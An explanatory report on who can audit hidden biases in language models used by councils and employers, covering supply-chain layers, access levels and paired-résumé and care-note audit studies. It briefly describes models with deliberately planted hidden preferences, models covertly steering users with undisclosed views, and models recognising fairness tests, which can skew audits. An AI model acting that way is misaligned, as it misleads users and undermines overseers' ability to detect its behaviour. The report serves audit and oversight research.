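# Who Audits Hidden Behavioural Biases in Language Models Used by Institutions, and What Access an Audit Needs

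## How a language model sits inside an institution, and who could check it

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Employers use these models to rank job applicants, councils and hospitals use them to write up notes about residents and patients, and government agencies use them to draft and summarise documents. An audit systematically checks a system against a stated claim or standard and reports the result to someone who can act on it. A bias audit checks whether the model treats people or viewpoints unequally. This is hard to find out, partly because institutions seldom build the models they use. A developer trains the model, a vendor (sometimes the same company) builds a product on it, and the institution (the deployer) uses that product in its decisions or records.

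### One product and its layers

Magic Notes is a note-taking tool for social workers, sold by the British company Beam. More than 100 UK councils were piloting it in late 2025, according to *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?*, a study by the UK innovation foundation Nesta.

Camden Council's *Full Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2025), which the London borough prepared for a six-week trial, describes how a language model helps write social care records. A social worker uses a work phone to record a conversation about someone's health, money, living situation and care needs. Whisper, a speech-recognition model made by OpenAI, transcribes the recording. An OpenAI language model then writes a summary, following prompts that the council has agreed. The social worker checks the draft and pastes it into the council's case management system, where it becomes part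 of the record used in later decisions about care.

Camden's assessment describes a demonstration in which two practitioners role-played a meeting. The one playing the resident mentioned in passing some trouble using a phone, and the summary included a suggestion to look into technology training. Neither practitioner had noticed the remark, and the council reasonably counted the software's catching it as a benefit. But this also means that the software now helps sort remarks into needs and small talk. If it picked up such remarks more often from men than from women, each note would still look fine on its own.

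Bias can enter at several points. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's outlook as built up in layers: the training text, the tuning, the system prompt, the application and the live conversation. The base model picks up associations from its training text, such as the assumption that doctors are men and nurses women. The developer then tunes it with example answers and human ratings, so the raters' preferences and the company's written rules also shape it. Outsiders generally see neither the training data nor the details of the tuning.

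The vendor chooses the model, may tune it further, and writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before every user's message and that the user usually never sees. Beam told Nesta that it mostly used OpenAI's GPT-4o at the time, but also Google's Gemini and others, depending on what worked best for a given council. Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*, a public transparency record from December 2025, names only an "OpenAI large language model". A Newcastle resident who read a published bias test of GPT-4o would not be able to tell from the record whether the test was relevant to their own case notes.

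The deployer's settings and data also affect the summary. Each council has its own summary templates, and a template that covers family support but not pain will affect what the model leaves out. Newcastle uses speech recognition from another firm, Deepgram, with Whisper as a fallback, and acknowledges in its record a risk of unfair outcomes for people with strong accents or atypical language. Such transcription errors pass straight into the summary, even if the language model has no bias of its own.

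Finally, the social worker sees the transcript and the draft, which are enough to correct a mistake about one person but don't show what the same system would have written about a different person with the same needs.

Nobody in this chain can see the whole system. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position is Power* that developers write foundational instructions and that companies building applications add more, often without seeing what others have written. Asking the model does not solve this, because it can be told not to reveal its rules, as in one system prompt that Microsoft's Azure service suggested to its customers. Researchers use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what each party can see beyond its own contractual partners. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traces the term to work from 2023.

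Secrecy is only part of the explanation. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a supplier may not know it has created a risk, and that some risks arise only when one company's component meets another's. This last case is the hardest to audit, because each company could test its own component honestly and find nothing.

### What makes a bias hidden

A behavioural bias is a systematic difference in how a model responds that depends on something that should not matter to the task, such as a person's sex or the political side of a question. Murray-Rust and colleagues object that bias is always relative to some standard, which people often leave unstated. They cite a review in which 82% of 189 papers on AI bias gave no working definition of it. They accept that the idea works where law or policy sets an external standard. This is mostly true of care notes and job applications.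 For example, two people with the same care needs should have the same needs on file. The objection is stronger for political even-handedness, where people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

A hidden bias is an undisclosed behavioural bias, intended or not, that no single output reveals. Current models show this kind of behaviour. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) counted a response as covert steering if it gave one-sided praise or criticism on an issue without disclosing that the model held a view. Models stated a view as their own in nearly every response when asked to argue a position, but in fewer than one in ten when given a hypothetical, where one-sided criticism still appeared. *Value Leakage* (2026) found something similar in a task about choosing activities. Biased models' choices typically tracked the preference scores they had given more closely than their scores for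 what would benefit the user. The paper concludes that people who read only the responses would probably be misled.

Hidden biases have different origins, and it helps to keep three apart.

Some hidden biases are unintended and come from the training data. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, describes this kind of bias as unavoidable in models that learn from human writing. The developer may not know it is there.

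Someone who controls a model's tuning or instructions can also deliberately make it favour a product, a party or a group. *Distill to Detect* (2026) illustrates this with a model that has an unjustified preference for Fanta. An auditor who does not know the topic of the bias has to guess it, because the model behaves normally in any test that does not touch on soft drinks.

A third sort of bias appears only in certain contexts. Neumann and colleagues gave six commercial models the same demographic information about 50 groups, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. They had the models describe the groups and rank them in 40 scenarios about allocating resources. All six produced more biased descriptions when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference grew with model size. System prompts could also push the rankings further from the baseline. The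 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact effects may not carry over to newer ones, but an audit that tests a model without the vendor's system prompt can probably still miss a bias that the product has.

The categories overlap, since a person can plant a bias that appears only in one context. An auditor who only sends questions and reads answers also often can't tell whether a bias was deliberate. *Advising or Convincing?*, for example, attributes its results to something trained into each model, "whether deliberate or not".

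### Measuring a difference

Auditors commonly use two simple measures. The demographic parity gap is the distance between two groups' average outcomes:

|average outcome for group A − average outcome for group B|

Suppose a ranking tool shortlists 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The gap is |0.60 − 0.45| = 0.15.

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. For the women in this example it is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75.

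The impact ratio can change while the gap stays the same. If the tool shortlisted 20 of 100 men and 5 of 100 women, the gap would still be 0.15, but the impact ratio would fall to 0.25. Either measure can be applied to summaries only if there is an outcome to count, such as whether the summary mentions a health need that appears in the transcript.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) notes that no single query can reveal the gap, because it is a difference between averages. A social worker reading one summary at a time therefore cannot spot it. Even a hundred people per group gives only an imprecise estimate. In the first example, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.01 to 0.29. With a thousand people per group and the same rates, it narrows to roughly 0.11 to 0.19.

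A gap does not prove unfair treatment either, because the men and women may have had different qualifications. A paired test addresses this by giving the model two inputs that differ in only one attribute, such as a name. *AI Insights* also lists equal opportunity, which compares error rates across groups. It warns that such measures often conflict, so someone has to choose one and defend the choice.

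### What to audit, and who might do it

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential paper on what to audit, proposes three connected layers. Governance audits examine the developer's procedures, lines of responsibility and records of how it built the model. Model audits test the model after initial training and before anyone adapts it for a product. Application audits test the products and continue after release. For Magic Notes, that would mean examining OpenAI, then GPT-4o, then the tool as councils use it. Findings from each layer inform the others, so an application auditor can use a weakness found in the model to decide where to look.

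Mökander and colleagues placed discrimination mostly at the application layer, because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and the jurisdiction. Yet they wanted governance and model audits to be compulsory and application audits to be more selective, so the audit most likely to find unequal treatment might not happen. They also left vendors' organisations out of the governance layer because they considered them too numerous and scattered to cover, so auditors would examine Beam's product but not its internal procedures.

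They did not settle who should do the auditing. The candidates see different things and have different reasons to look.

The developer has the most access to the model, including its weights, training data and internal test results. It has good reason to find an embarrassing fault before a customer does, but less reason to publish it. It also knows little about a council's templates or residents.

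The vendor knows its own prompts and can test the whole product. Beam told Nesta that it assesses every language model for bias, including around accent, language comprehension and gender, but its response gave no results. A Magic Notes leaflet for residents describes the tool as transcribing "accurately and unbiasedly", a claim an audit could test. But a vendor also has a commercial interest in its product. In hiring, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), vendors know which groups of applicants their systems filter out and still present themselves as suppliers of neutral technology.

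Unlike the other two, the deployer has the real cases and access to the people in them, so it could compare the notes on hundreds of residents. But councils' evaluations seem to have focused mostly on efficiency rather than on people receiving care. Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found this after interviewing 39 social workers across 17 local authorities.

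Newcastle's record shows how this can happen without any bad faith. Against the risk of unfair outcomes it sets Beam's reported 98% transcription accuracy, co-designed and tested templates, and checks by staff. It lists no comparison between groups. An overall figure of 98% is compatible with 99% accuracy for nine speakers in ten and 89% for the tenth. (Newcastle did at least publish. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* requires such records of central government departments and only encourages them elsewhere.)

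Deployers can lose the evidence, too. Councils typically have recordings deleted after 30 to 60 days, according to Nesta, for good privacy reasons. Once the recording and transcript are gone, nobody can check a summary against what the resident said.

An independent auditor is not the developer, vendor or deployer, and none of them controls its findings. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades independence from self-review up to an auditor that has enforceable rights of access and is appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company. Most outside audits of algorithms today fall in between, with a separate organisation doing the work and the audited company paying for it. Mökander and colleagues worried about this arrangement because an auditing firm that needs repeat business has a motive to be lenient.

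Independence also doesn't help much without evidence. Nesta had an independent expert assess Magic Notes, but the expert relied mainly on surveys and interviews from more than 50 council pilots and on tests by Beam's own engineers. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* describes a study by two researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, of usage and feedback from 91 staff in three councils. Staff reported inaccuracies and assumptions in the summaries, but their feedback isn't enough to tell whether the errors affect one group of residents more than others.

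Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They write about safety and security rather than bias, but the warning applies just as well to a product whose vendor can switch models.

Regulators and courts, unlike the others, may be able to compel disclosure. A regulator looks for breaches of the law it enforces and can miss anything outside that law or its staff's expertise. A court gets involved only after somebody sues, which is an obstacle when the people affected cannot notice a bias. It may then be able to order several companies in the chain to hand over records, but only those relevant to the claim.

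### Four kinds of access

What an auditor can find depends on the access they have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can show about bias |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's choosing, and the outputs | Whether answers differ between groups in the cases tried |
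| Grey-box | The same, plus some internal signals, such as the probabilities of possible words | Leanings too slight to change the answer, often with fewer queries |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal activations, and the ability to tune it further | Where in the model a difference arises, and some behaviour that ordinary questions do not bring out |
| Outside-the-box | Material around the model: training data, system prompts, internal test results, logs, staff | Which layer a difference came from, and what the companies knew |

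Authors use these terms differently. The "white-box" auditing that Mökander and colleagues ask for also covers a developer's documents, premises and personnel, much of which Casper and colleagues would call "outside-the-box".

Most outsiders can get only black-box access, which is enough to estimate a demographic parity gap. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) treats the auditor's own questions and the answers to them as the only trustworthy evidence, and disregards whatever the company discloses about itself. Whether black-box access is enough for a sound audit is disputed.

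Grey-box access can greatly reduce the number of queries an audit needs. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) measured this on classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. For one classifier, an audit needed 2,349 queries on average when the auditor saw only the decisions, and 708 when the auditor also saw the raw scores behind them. In an easier test, the figures were 191 and 77.

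Access to one layer does not bring access to the next. Diakopoulos (2026) observes in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an auditor may need access from several companies at once. Newcastle could open its templates and case records to an auditor, and Beam could open its prompts, but neither could hand over the weights of OpenAI's model. An auditor with only a Newcastle login could play the tool matched recordings and measure a difference in the summaries, but could not say for certain whether the template, the prompt or the model caused it.

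## Testing hiring models from outside with matched résumés

An auditor with only black-box access can run a paired test of how a language model screens job applicants, usually by submitting two résumés that are identical except for the name. Social scientists used the same idea to test human employers decades before language models existed.

### From employers to models

Records of real applicants can't easily show whether an employer discriminates, because employers see things about applicants that researchers don't. Some researchers sent pairs of actors to job interviews instead, but the actors knew the purpose of the study and no two were really alike. Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided both problems in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) by sending employers only résumés.

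Bertrand and Mullainathan took résumés from job websites, removed the names and contact details, and swapped Boston schools and employers for Chicago ones and vice versa, so that the résumés looked real but belonged to nobody. From Massachusetts birth certificates they picked first names that were much more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which many people did not associate with the expected group. They put the remaining names on the résumés at random, so that differences in qualifications could not explain a gap in callbacks, and sent nearly 5,000 résumés in reply to more than 1,300 job adverts. Applicants with White-sounding names needed about 10 résumés for each callback, and applicants with Black-sounding names about 15.

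Kline, Rose and Walters ran a much larger version in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies through the companies' own job portals, with up to four Black–White pairs for each vacancy. Employers contacted the applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often. Companies differed widely, and 23 of them accounted for nearly 40% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. There was no significant average gap between men and women, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

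With a language model, the auditor writes a profile, copies it under different names, sends each copy in a separate request with the same instructions, and counts the answers each name receives. In one respect this is a cleaner experiment than sending résumés to employers. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so field researchers have to vary other details at random and rely on averages. The model processes each request without access to the other, so the copies can be identical except for the name.

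Testing with matched résumés is also cheap. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* that GPT-4o costs about $10.50 per thousand résumés. At that price, an audit with 24,000 pairs (48,000 résumés) would cost around $500 per model.

### Fourteen models and one prompt

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the design of Kline and colleagues to fourteen models from eight companies. They started from 6,006 entry-level US job postings and built four pairs of candidates for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in their first and last names. In the system prompt, they told the model that it was an HR hiring manager and had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. For thirteen of the models,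 they also compared men with women, using 48,048 pairs.

The table gives the gaps in percentage points. A positive number means the model favoured White names or men, and a negative number means it favoured Black names or women. "Unclear" marks a gap whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| Model | Callback rate in the race test | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
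| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (unclear) | +0.11 (unclear) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (unclear) | −0.68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 (unclear) | −0.53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 (unclear) | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 (unclear) |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
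| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, was the only model to favour White names, and the only one to clearly favour men. Gao and colleagues write that its race gap exceeds the gap in the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, which they put at 1.6 points. But Kline and colleagues' headline figure is 2.1 points, about the same as the model's gap. All thirteen later models have negative race gaps. Nine of these gaps are clearly different from zero, and seven remain so after a correction for testing fourteen models at once.

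Claude 3 Haiku advanced only about a quarter of candidates, so its 5.8-point gender gap means it advanced roughly 28% of women and 22% of men, an impact ratio of about 0.79. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced nearly everyone, so its 2.12-point race gap gives a ratio of about 0.98.

Gao and colleagues read the results as a reversal between generations of models, and suggest that changes to the training done after a model's initial training caused it. There is good evidence that many recent models slightly favour Black and female names in this task, but much weaker evidence for a reversal, because a single model represents all of 2023. The later models don't show a steady trend either. Two Llama models from 2024 have race gaps of −3.01 and −0.16, while GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) has no clear gap and GLM-5.1 (April 2026) has the second largest gap in favour of Black names. The proposed explanation is a guess,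 because Gao and colleagues did not examine how the companies trained their models.

GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of candidates in the race test but 45% in the gender test, with the same prompt. Gao and colleagues don't explain this difference, which is far larger than any gap they report.

Other audits have found a similar pattern. Knowledge at Wharton summarises a test of eleven models by Prasanna Tambe and colleagues, in which women and members of racial minorities got slightly higher ratings than White men with the same application. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that women with Japanese names scored 0.162 points higher than men on average across five models. Only Llama 3.3 70B showed no statistically significant effect, which may be due to sample size. The Japanese audit had about 600 pairs per model, whereas Gao and colleagues needed 48,048 pairs to establish a half-point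 gap in the same model.

### How many pairs an audit needs

Pairs in which both candidates get the same answer say nothing about which group the model prefers. Let *n* be the number of pairs, *b* the number in which only the White-named candidate got a yes, and *c* the number in which only the Black-named candidate did. Then

gap = (b − c) / n

For GPT-3.5-turbo, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443, so the gap is 510 / 24,024, or 2.12%. A standard check called McNemar's test asks whether *b* and *c* are further apart than coin flips would make them:

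χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. For GPT-3.5-turbo the result is about 186.

The precision of the gap depends on how often the two answers differ. If *d* is the share of pairs with different answers, (b + c) / n, the standard error of the gap is approximately

√(d / n)

Suppose that 10% of pairs get different answers.

| Pairs | Standard error | Smallest observed gap that is significant | True gap that the audit would find 80% of the time |
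|---|---|---|---|
| 24,024 | 0.20 points | 0.4 points | 0.57 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0 points | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 200 | 2.2 points | 4.4 points | 6.3 points |

The third column shows 1.96 standard errors, which is usually taken as the smallest gap an audit can detect. This slightly overstates the audit's sensitivity, because an auditor would miss a true gap of exactly that size about half the time. A true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, shown in the last column, for an auditor to have a reasonable chance of finding it.

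An employer who tested 200 pairs would therefore probably have missed every race gap that Gao and colleagues found, including the largest. In such a test, the two résumés would get different outcomes in only about 20 pairs, and 14 or 15 of those would have to favour the same race before the employer could rule out chance. The detectable gap shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes four times as many pairs.

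Pairing greatly reduces the sample an auditor needs. If a model advances half of all candidates, comparing two unrelated groups of *n* people gives a standard error of √(0.5 / n) for the difference in advancement rates. The auditor would need five times as many people in each group to match the precision of *n* pairs.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues used each job posting four times, so they checked their intervals by resampling whole postings. They also set the models' randomness to zero and treated each answer as fixed, but other researchers have found that this setting doesn't guarantee the same answer every time. Random changes in the answers favour neither group on average, but they raise *d* and make the result less precise.

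### When the test creates the result

A large sample does not make up for a badly designed question. A benchmark on charitable aid found that models favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether this also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 12 profiles per field under 40 names and gave them to five models, which rated each application from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected it, or ranked four at once with ties allowed. They specified the main test before collecting any data.

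The reversal did not appear. Across 40,726 requests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The way the test presented the candidates did affect the answers.

When the four applications were identical except for names that suggested different races, the models tied them every time. The models also tied every set in which the four candidates had the same race and sex and differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models have no racial preference. The models may have responded to the matching text, or they may have recognised a test. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because when asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described 89% of both kinds of set as a fairness or bias test.

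Forbidding ties to fix this creates a different problem, because a model that has to choose between identical candidates may choose by the order in which they appear. Suppose a model picks the first candidate in 70 of 100 identical pairs, and the auditor always lists the White name first. The selection rates are 0.70 and 0.30 and the impact ratio is 0.43, although the names had no effect. If the auditor reverses the order in half of the pairs, both rates become 0.50.

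In 41,717 paired comparisons, *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that forced choices produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 because of format and position effects, without genuine bias. Anyone who took that ratio at face value would conclude that the model discriminated severely.

To make the ranking test usable, Vohra and Ravikiran hid the comparison by giving the models four candidates of different quality. Across the sets, each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. The models' responses mentioned a fairness test unprompted in only 2% of these sets. Being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The difference between these effects is uncertain, so their conclusion that verdicts reflect the audit's construction more than demographic bias is slightly stronger than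 the results support. Still, order mattered about as much as names, if not more.

The order effect also varies in direction. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs by adding or removing known qualifications, and gave them to four other models. All four picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked it less than half the time when it came first, so the order outweighed the difference in qualifications. An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction and has to show candidates in every order.

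Gao and colleagues avoided order effects by having the models judge one candidate at a time. This format is also the least likely to reveal the test, since the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study never identified a single application as a fairness test without being asked. But its yes-or-no answers can miss differences in how a model rates candidates. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, yet it shortlisted the candidate every time. A model could therefore score candidates with certain names several points lower and still pass a yes-or-no audit.

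Careful auditors also make mistakes. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, a reworded prompt seemed to lower the ratings of Black-named candidates by 0.32 points. A scheduling error had caused this by assigning Black names to weaker applications more often than White names. On the same applications, the difference was about 0.01 points.

They found this because they were looking for errors. They also tested whether their method could detect a real bias by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings. The method recovered 0.48 of a planted 0.50, but could not distinguish a planted 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. So "no significant bias" here means no large bias. In the hiring ratings, Black-named candidates scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, the same direction that Gao and colleagues found.

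The same model can favour women in one paired test and men in another. In the callback test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked it and four other models to estimate salaries, and GPT-4o-mini's estimates averaged $899 higher for men. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and had each model play two kinds of recruiter. Average estimates were higher for the men's versions in all ten combinations of model and recruiter type, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

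Here the men's and women's résumés differed in wording as well as in names and pronouns. The men's had words such as "decisive" and the women's had words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women this way. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately from the gender, so that some men had the feminine wording and some women the masculine. Masculine wording raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and recruiter, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in four. For GPT-4o-mini, the male name, title and pronouns had no detectable effect, and the estimates slightly favoured women.

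For this model, the apparent contradiction mostly goes away because the men's advantage came from résumé wording. The advantage still matters to applicants because real résumés differ in wording, but an employer would have to fix it differently from a bias about names.

### What a swapped name cannot reach

All of these model audits used the researchers' own prompts. Gao and colleagues gave the models the firm, job title, location and date of each posting, but no job description. A commercial screening product has its vendor's system prompt, software that extracts information from résumés, usually a cut-off score, and often a recruiter who sees only the top of the list. Any of these could create a gap or remove one. Even adding realistic detail to a prompt can make a difference. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates once they did so, as Keita and colleagues note.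 An audit of GPT-5.4-mini alone therefore can't establish whether a product built on it is biased.

Outsiders can test the whole hiring process by sending employers fictitious job applications, as Kline and colleagues did. Those applications went through real portals and whatever software and staff the employers used to screen them. But the study took tens of thousands of applications, and outsiders can't tell from a callback whether a program or a person made the decision.

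A paired test also covers only the attributes the auditor thought to vary. Most name audits vary race and sex, and a name is only one of many clues to race. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) used anonymised résumés that contained subtle social and cultural markers. Models still tended to rank candidates with Chinese and Caucasian markers highest and those with Indian and Malay markers lowest, in direct comparisons and in scoring.

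Anzenberg and colleagues found large racial differences without using names. They gave nine general-purpose models about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs, with personal details removed. The lowest impact ratio for any racial group ranged from 0.64 to 0.81 across the models. A name swap could not have detected these differences. However, real applicants also differ in their qualifications, so the ratios do not isolate bias as a paired test does. The researchers work for Eightfold.ai, which sells hiring software, and were comparing these models with its own product, which scored 0.957.

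Some attributes that matter are not obvious in advance. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) covers education as well as race and gender. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes a test of whether a model prefers résumé summaries it wrote to ones people wrote. If it does, applicants who write their own are at a disadvantage regardless of the race or gender their names suggest.

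Roy and colleagues worked with Indian jobs, so they compared surnames from the officially recognised Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes with other surnames. An American list of names would not have covered these groups. They found no significant overall effect. Some pairs of names received very different scores on the same résumé, such as 55 for "Pooja Nadar" and 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy". But they picked these examples afterwards from many combinations, and other pairs differed in the opposite direction, so these differences may well be noise.

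Auditors look for bias in only a few places and may miss it elsewhere. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range by starting from a US government survey of how people spend their time. For activities from childcare to shopping, GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable choices. The model then played 20 different people from each of several groups and chose for each of them. The groups' choices differed significantly in 506 cases, spread across all 17 of the survey's areas of life. For example, personas described as Native American or Pacific Islander chose formal channels, such as an online booking form, 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian personas. Two other models ranked the groups in the same order in more than nine out of ten of the cases rerun on them.

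This is good evidence that unequal behaviour extends well beyond the settings auditors usually test. It does not show how common such behaviour is, because the researchers rewrote situations that produced no difference and tried again. The model was also playing members of a group rather than making decisions about them, so a tendency to portray Native Americans as informal is not yet evidence that a hiring tool would mark them down. The atlas covers many more situations than a résumé audit, but the researchers still chose which attributes to test (race, gender identity and political ideology), so the search would also have missed differences by age, disability or caste.

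Alexander and colleagues then asked 500 American adults which cases most deserved a review for bias. The participants compared pairs of cases from the atlas rather than looking for new biases, and made 8,010 choices. When different people saw the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Their written reasons suggest that a crowd has its own blind spots, because people tended to set aside differences they found realistic. In one case, female personas were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look scared, while another thought it "definitely fits".

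## Testing care-record summaries with an institution's own data

An institution that keeps case records can run a paired test on notes its own staff wrote, without inventing any people. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, did this with social care notes from a London local authority to find out whether language models summarise the same needs differently for men and women. Rickman also needed a way to measure differences in prose, because summaries don't provide the yes-or-no answers or scores that an auditor can count when testing a hiring model.

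### 617 notes and 29,616 summaries

The records date from 2010 to 2020 and cover 3,046 older people. Rickman used the short portrait of the person that a social worker writes in the needs assessment, and kept portraits of 200 to 500 words. Rickman removed notes that would not make sense with the sex changed, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence.

Llama 3, a model from Meta, then copied each note with the typing errors corrected, and rewrote that copy with the person's sex reversed. "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", "she" became "he", and everything else was supposed to stay the same. A program checked this by comparing the number of sentences and the words in each, ignoring words such as "man" and "woman", and Rickman discarded the pairs that didn't match. This left 617 pairs, 361 from notes about women and 256 from notes about men.

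Rickman tested Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024, and used two models from 2019, BART and T5, as benchmarks. Each of the four models summarised both versions of all 617 notes at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

Rickman compared the summaries in three ways:

- **Sentiment.** Two existing programs, Regard and SiEBERT, scored how positive each summary was. Rickman had first run three such programs on the paired notes themselves, and dropped the third because it scored the male and female versions differently.
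- **Themes.** Rickman made lists of words about physical health, mental health and physical appearance, plus a list of subjective words such as "rude", and counted them. The paired notes used these words equally often for both sexes, so any gap had to come from the summarising model.
- **Individual words.** A word counted as different only if it passed two statistical tests, one on the overall totals and one that compared versions of the same note.

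### What each model left out

In the table, a positive sentiment gap means the summaries of women were more positive. "Unclear" marks a gap that is not significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Sentiment gap (Regard) | Sentiment gap (SiEBERT) | Physical health words, women / men | Words that differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | −0.002 (unclear) | −0.006 (unclear) | 13,696 / 13,618 | 0 |
| Gemma | +0.007 | +0.042 | 14,391 / 15,065 | 34 |
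| BART | −0.004 (unclear) | +0.009 | 6,735 / 6,734 | 21 |
| T5 | −0.005 | −0.010 | 5,568 / 5,640 | 2 |

Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure, but it had prepared the notes, which might have made them easier for it to summarise consistently. Llama 3's role in preparing the notes would not explain Gemma's results, because Gemma received the same matched pairs.

Gemma used 4.7% more physical health words and 8.1% more mental health words in its summaries of men than in those of women. Because councils allocate care according to need, this difference suggests a bias against women. Sentiment scores alone would suggest the opposite, because the extra mentions of illness made the summaries of men more negative.

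This difference is small on average. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each sex, so the men's had about one extra physical health word in every five or six summaries. Some pairs differed much more. In one, Gemma wrote that an 84-year-old man "has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". For the same person described as a woman, it wrote, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." A care manager who read only the summaries would probably give the man priority.

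Gemma often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the man. Its summaries used the word "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. They used "unable" more often for men (373 times, against 276 for women), and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. But "able" was also more common for men, so Gemma was describing men more directly, not simply portraying them as less capable.

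The gap in diagnoses between men and women in Gemma's summaries arose mainly because the model left out women's conditions, not because it invented illnesses for men. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, in which a summary included a term that was missing from the original note.

Significance tests can miss differences that matter to one person. BART ended one woman's summary with the claim that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", and left this out of the man's. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, which is too few to rule out chance. Rickman points out that a single remark like this could still affect how a professional treats someone.

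### What the data holder could do, and what stayed unknown

Rickman had the weights of all four models but compared only inputs and outputs, so black-box access would have been enough for the analysis. Having the weights let Rickman run the models inside a secure environment, without sending the confidential notes to Meta or Google, and repeat runs at no charge per query. Because the models' answers vary at random, generating six summaries of each version made the estimates more precise.

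The secure environment prevented Rickman from using larger cloud hardware, and the available computer ran out of memory on notes over 500 words. Full care records can span decades, so the test covered much shorter texts than a council might want summarised.

Audits using hospital data face a similar trade-off between using realistic records and testing a wide range of models. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) studied how models rank emergency patients by urgency. They could use thousands of restricted hospital records only with models hosted in a secure system at Penn Medicine, a Philadelphia hospital group. They wanted to include outside models in their bias test, so they used a public sample of 205 patients instead.

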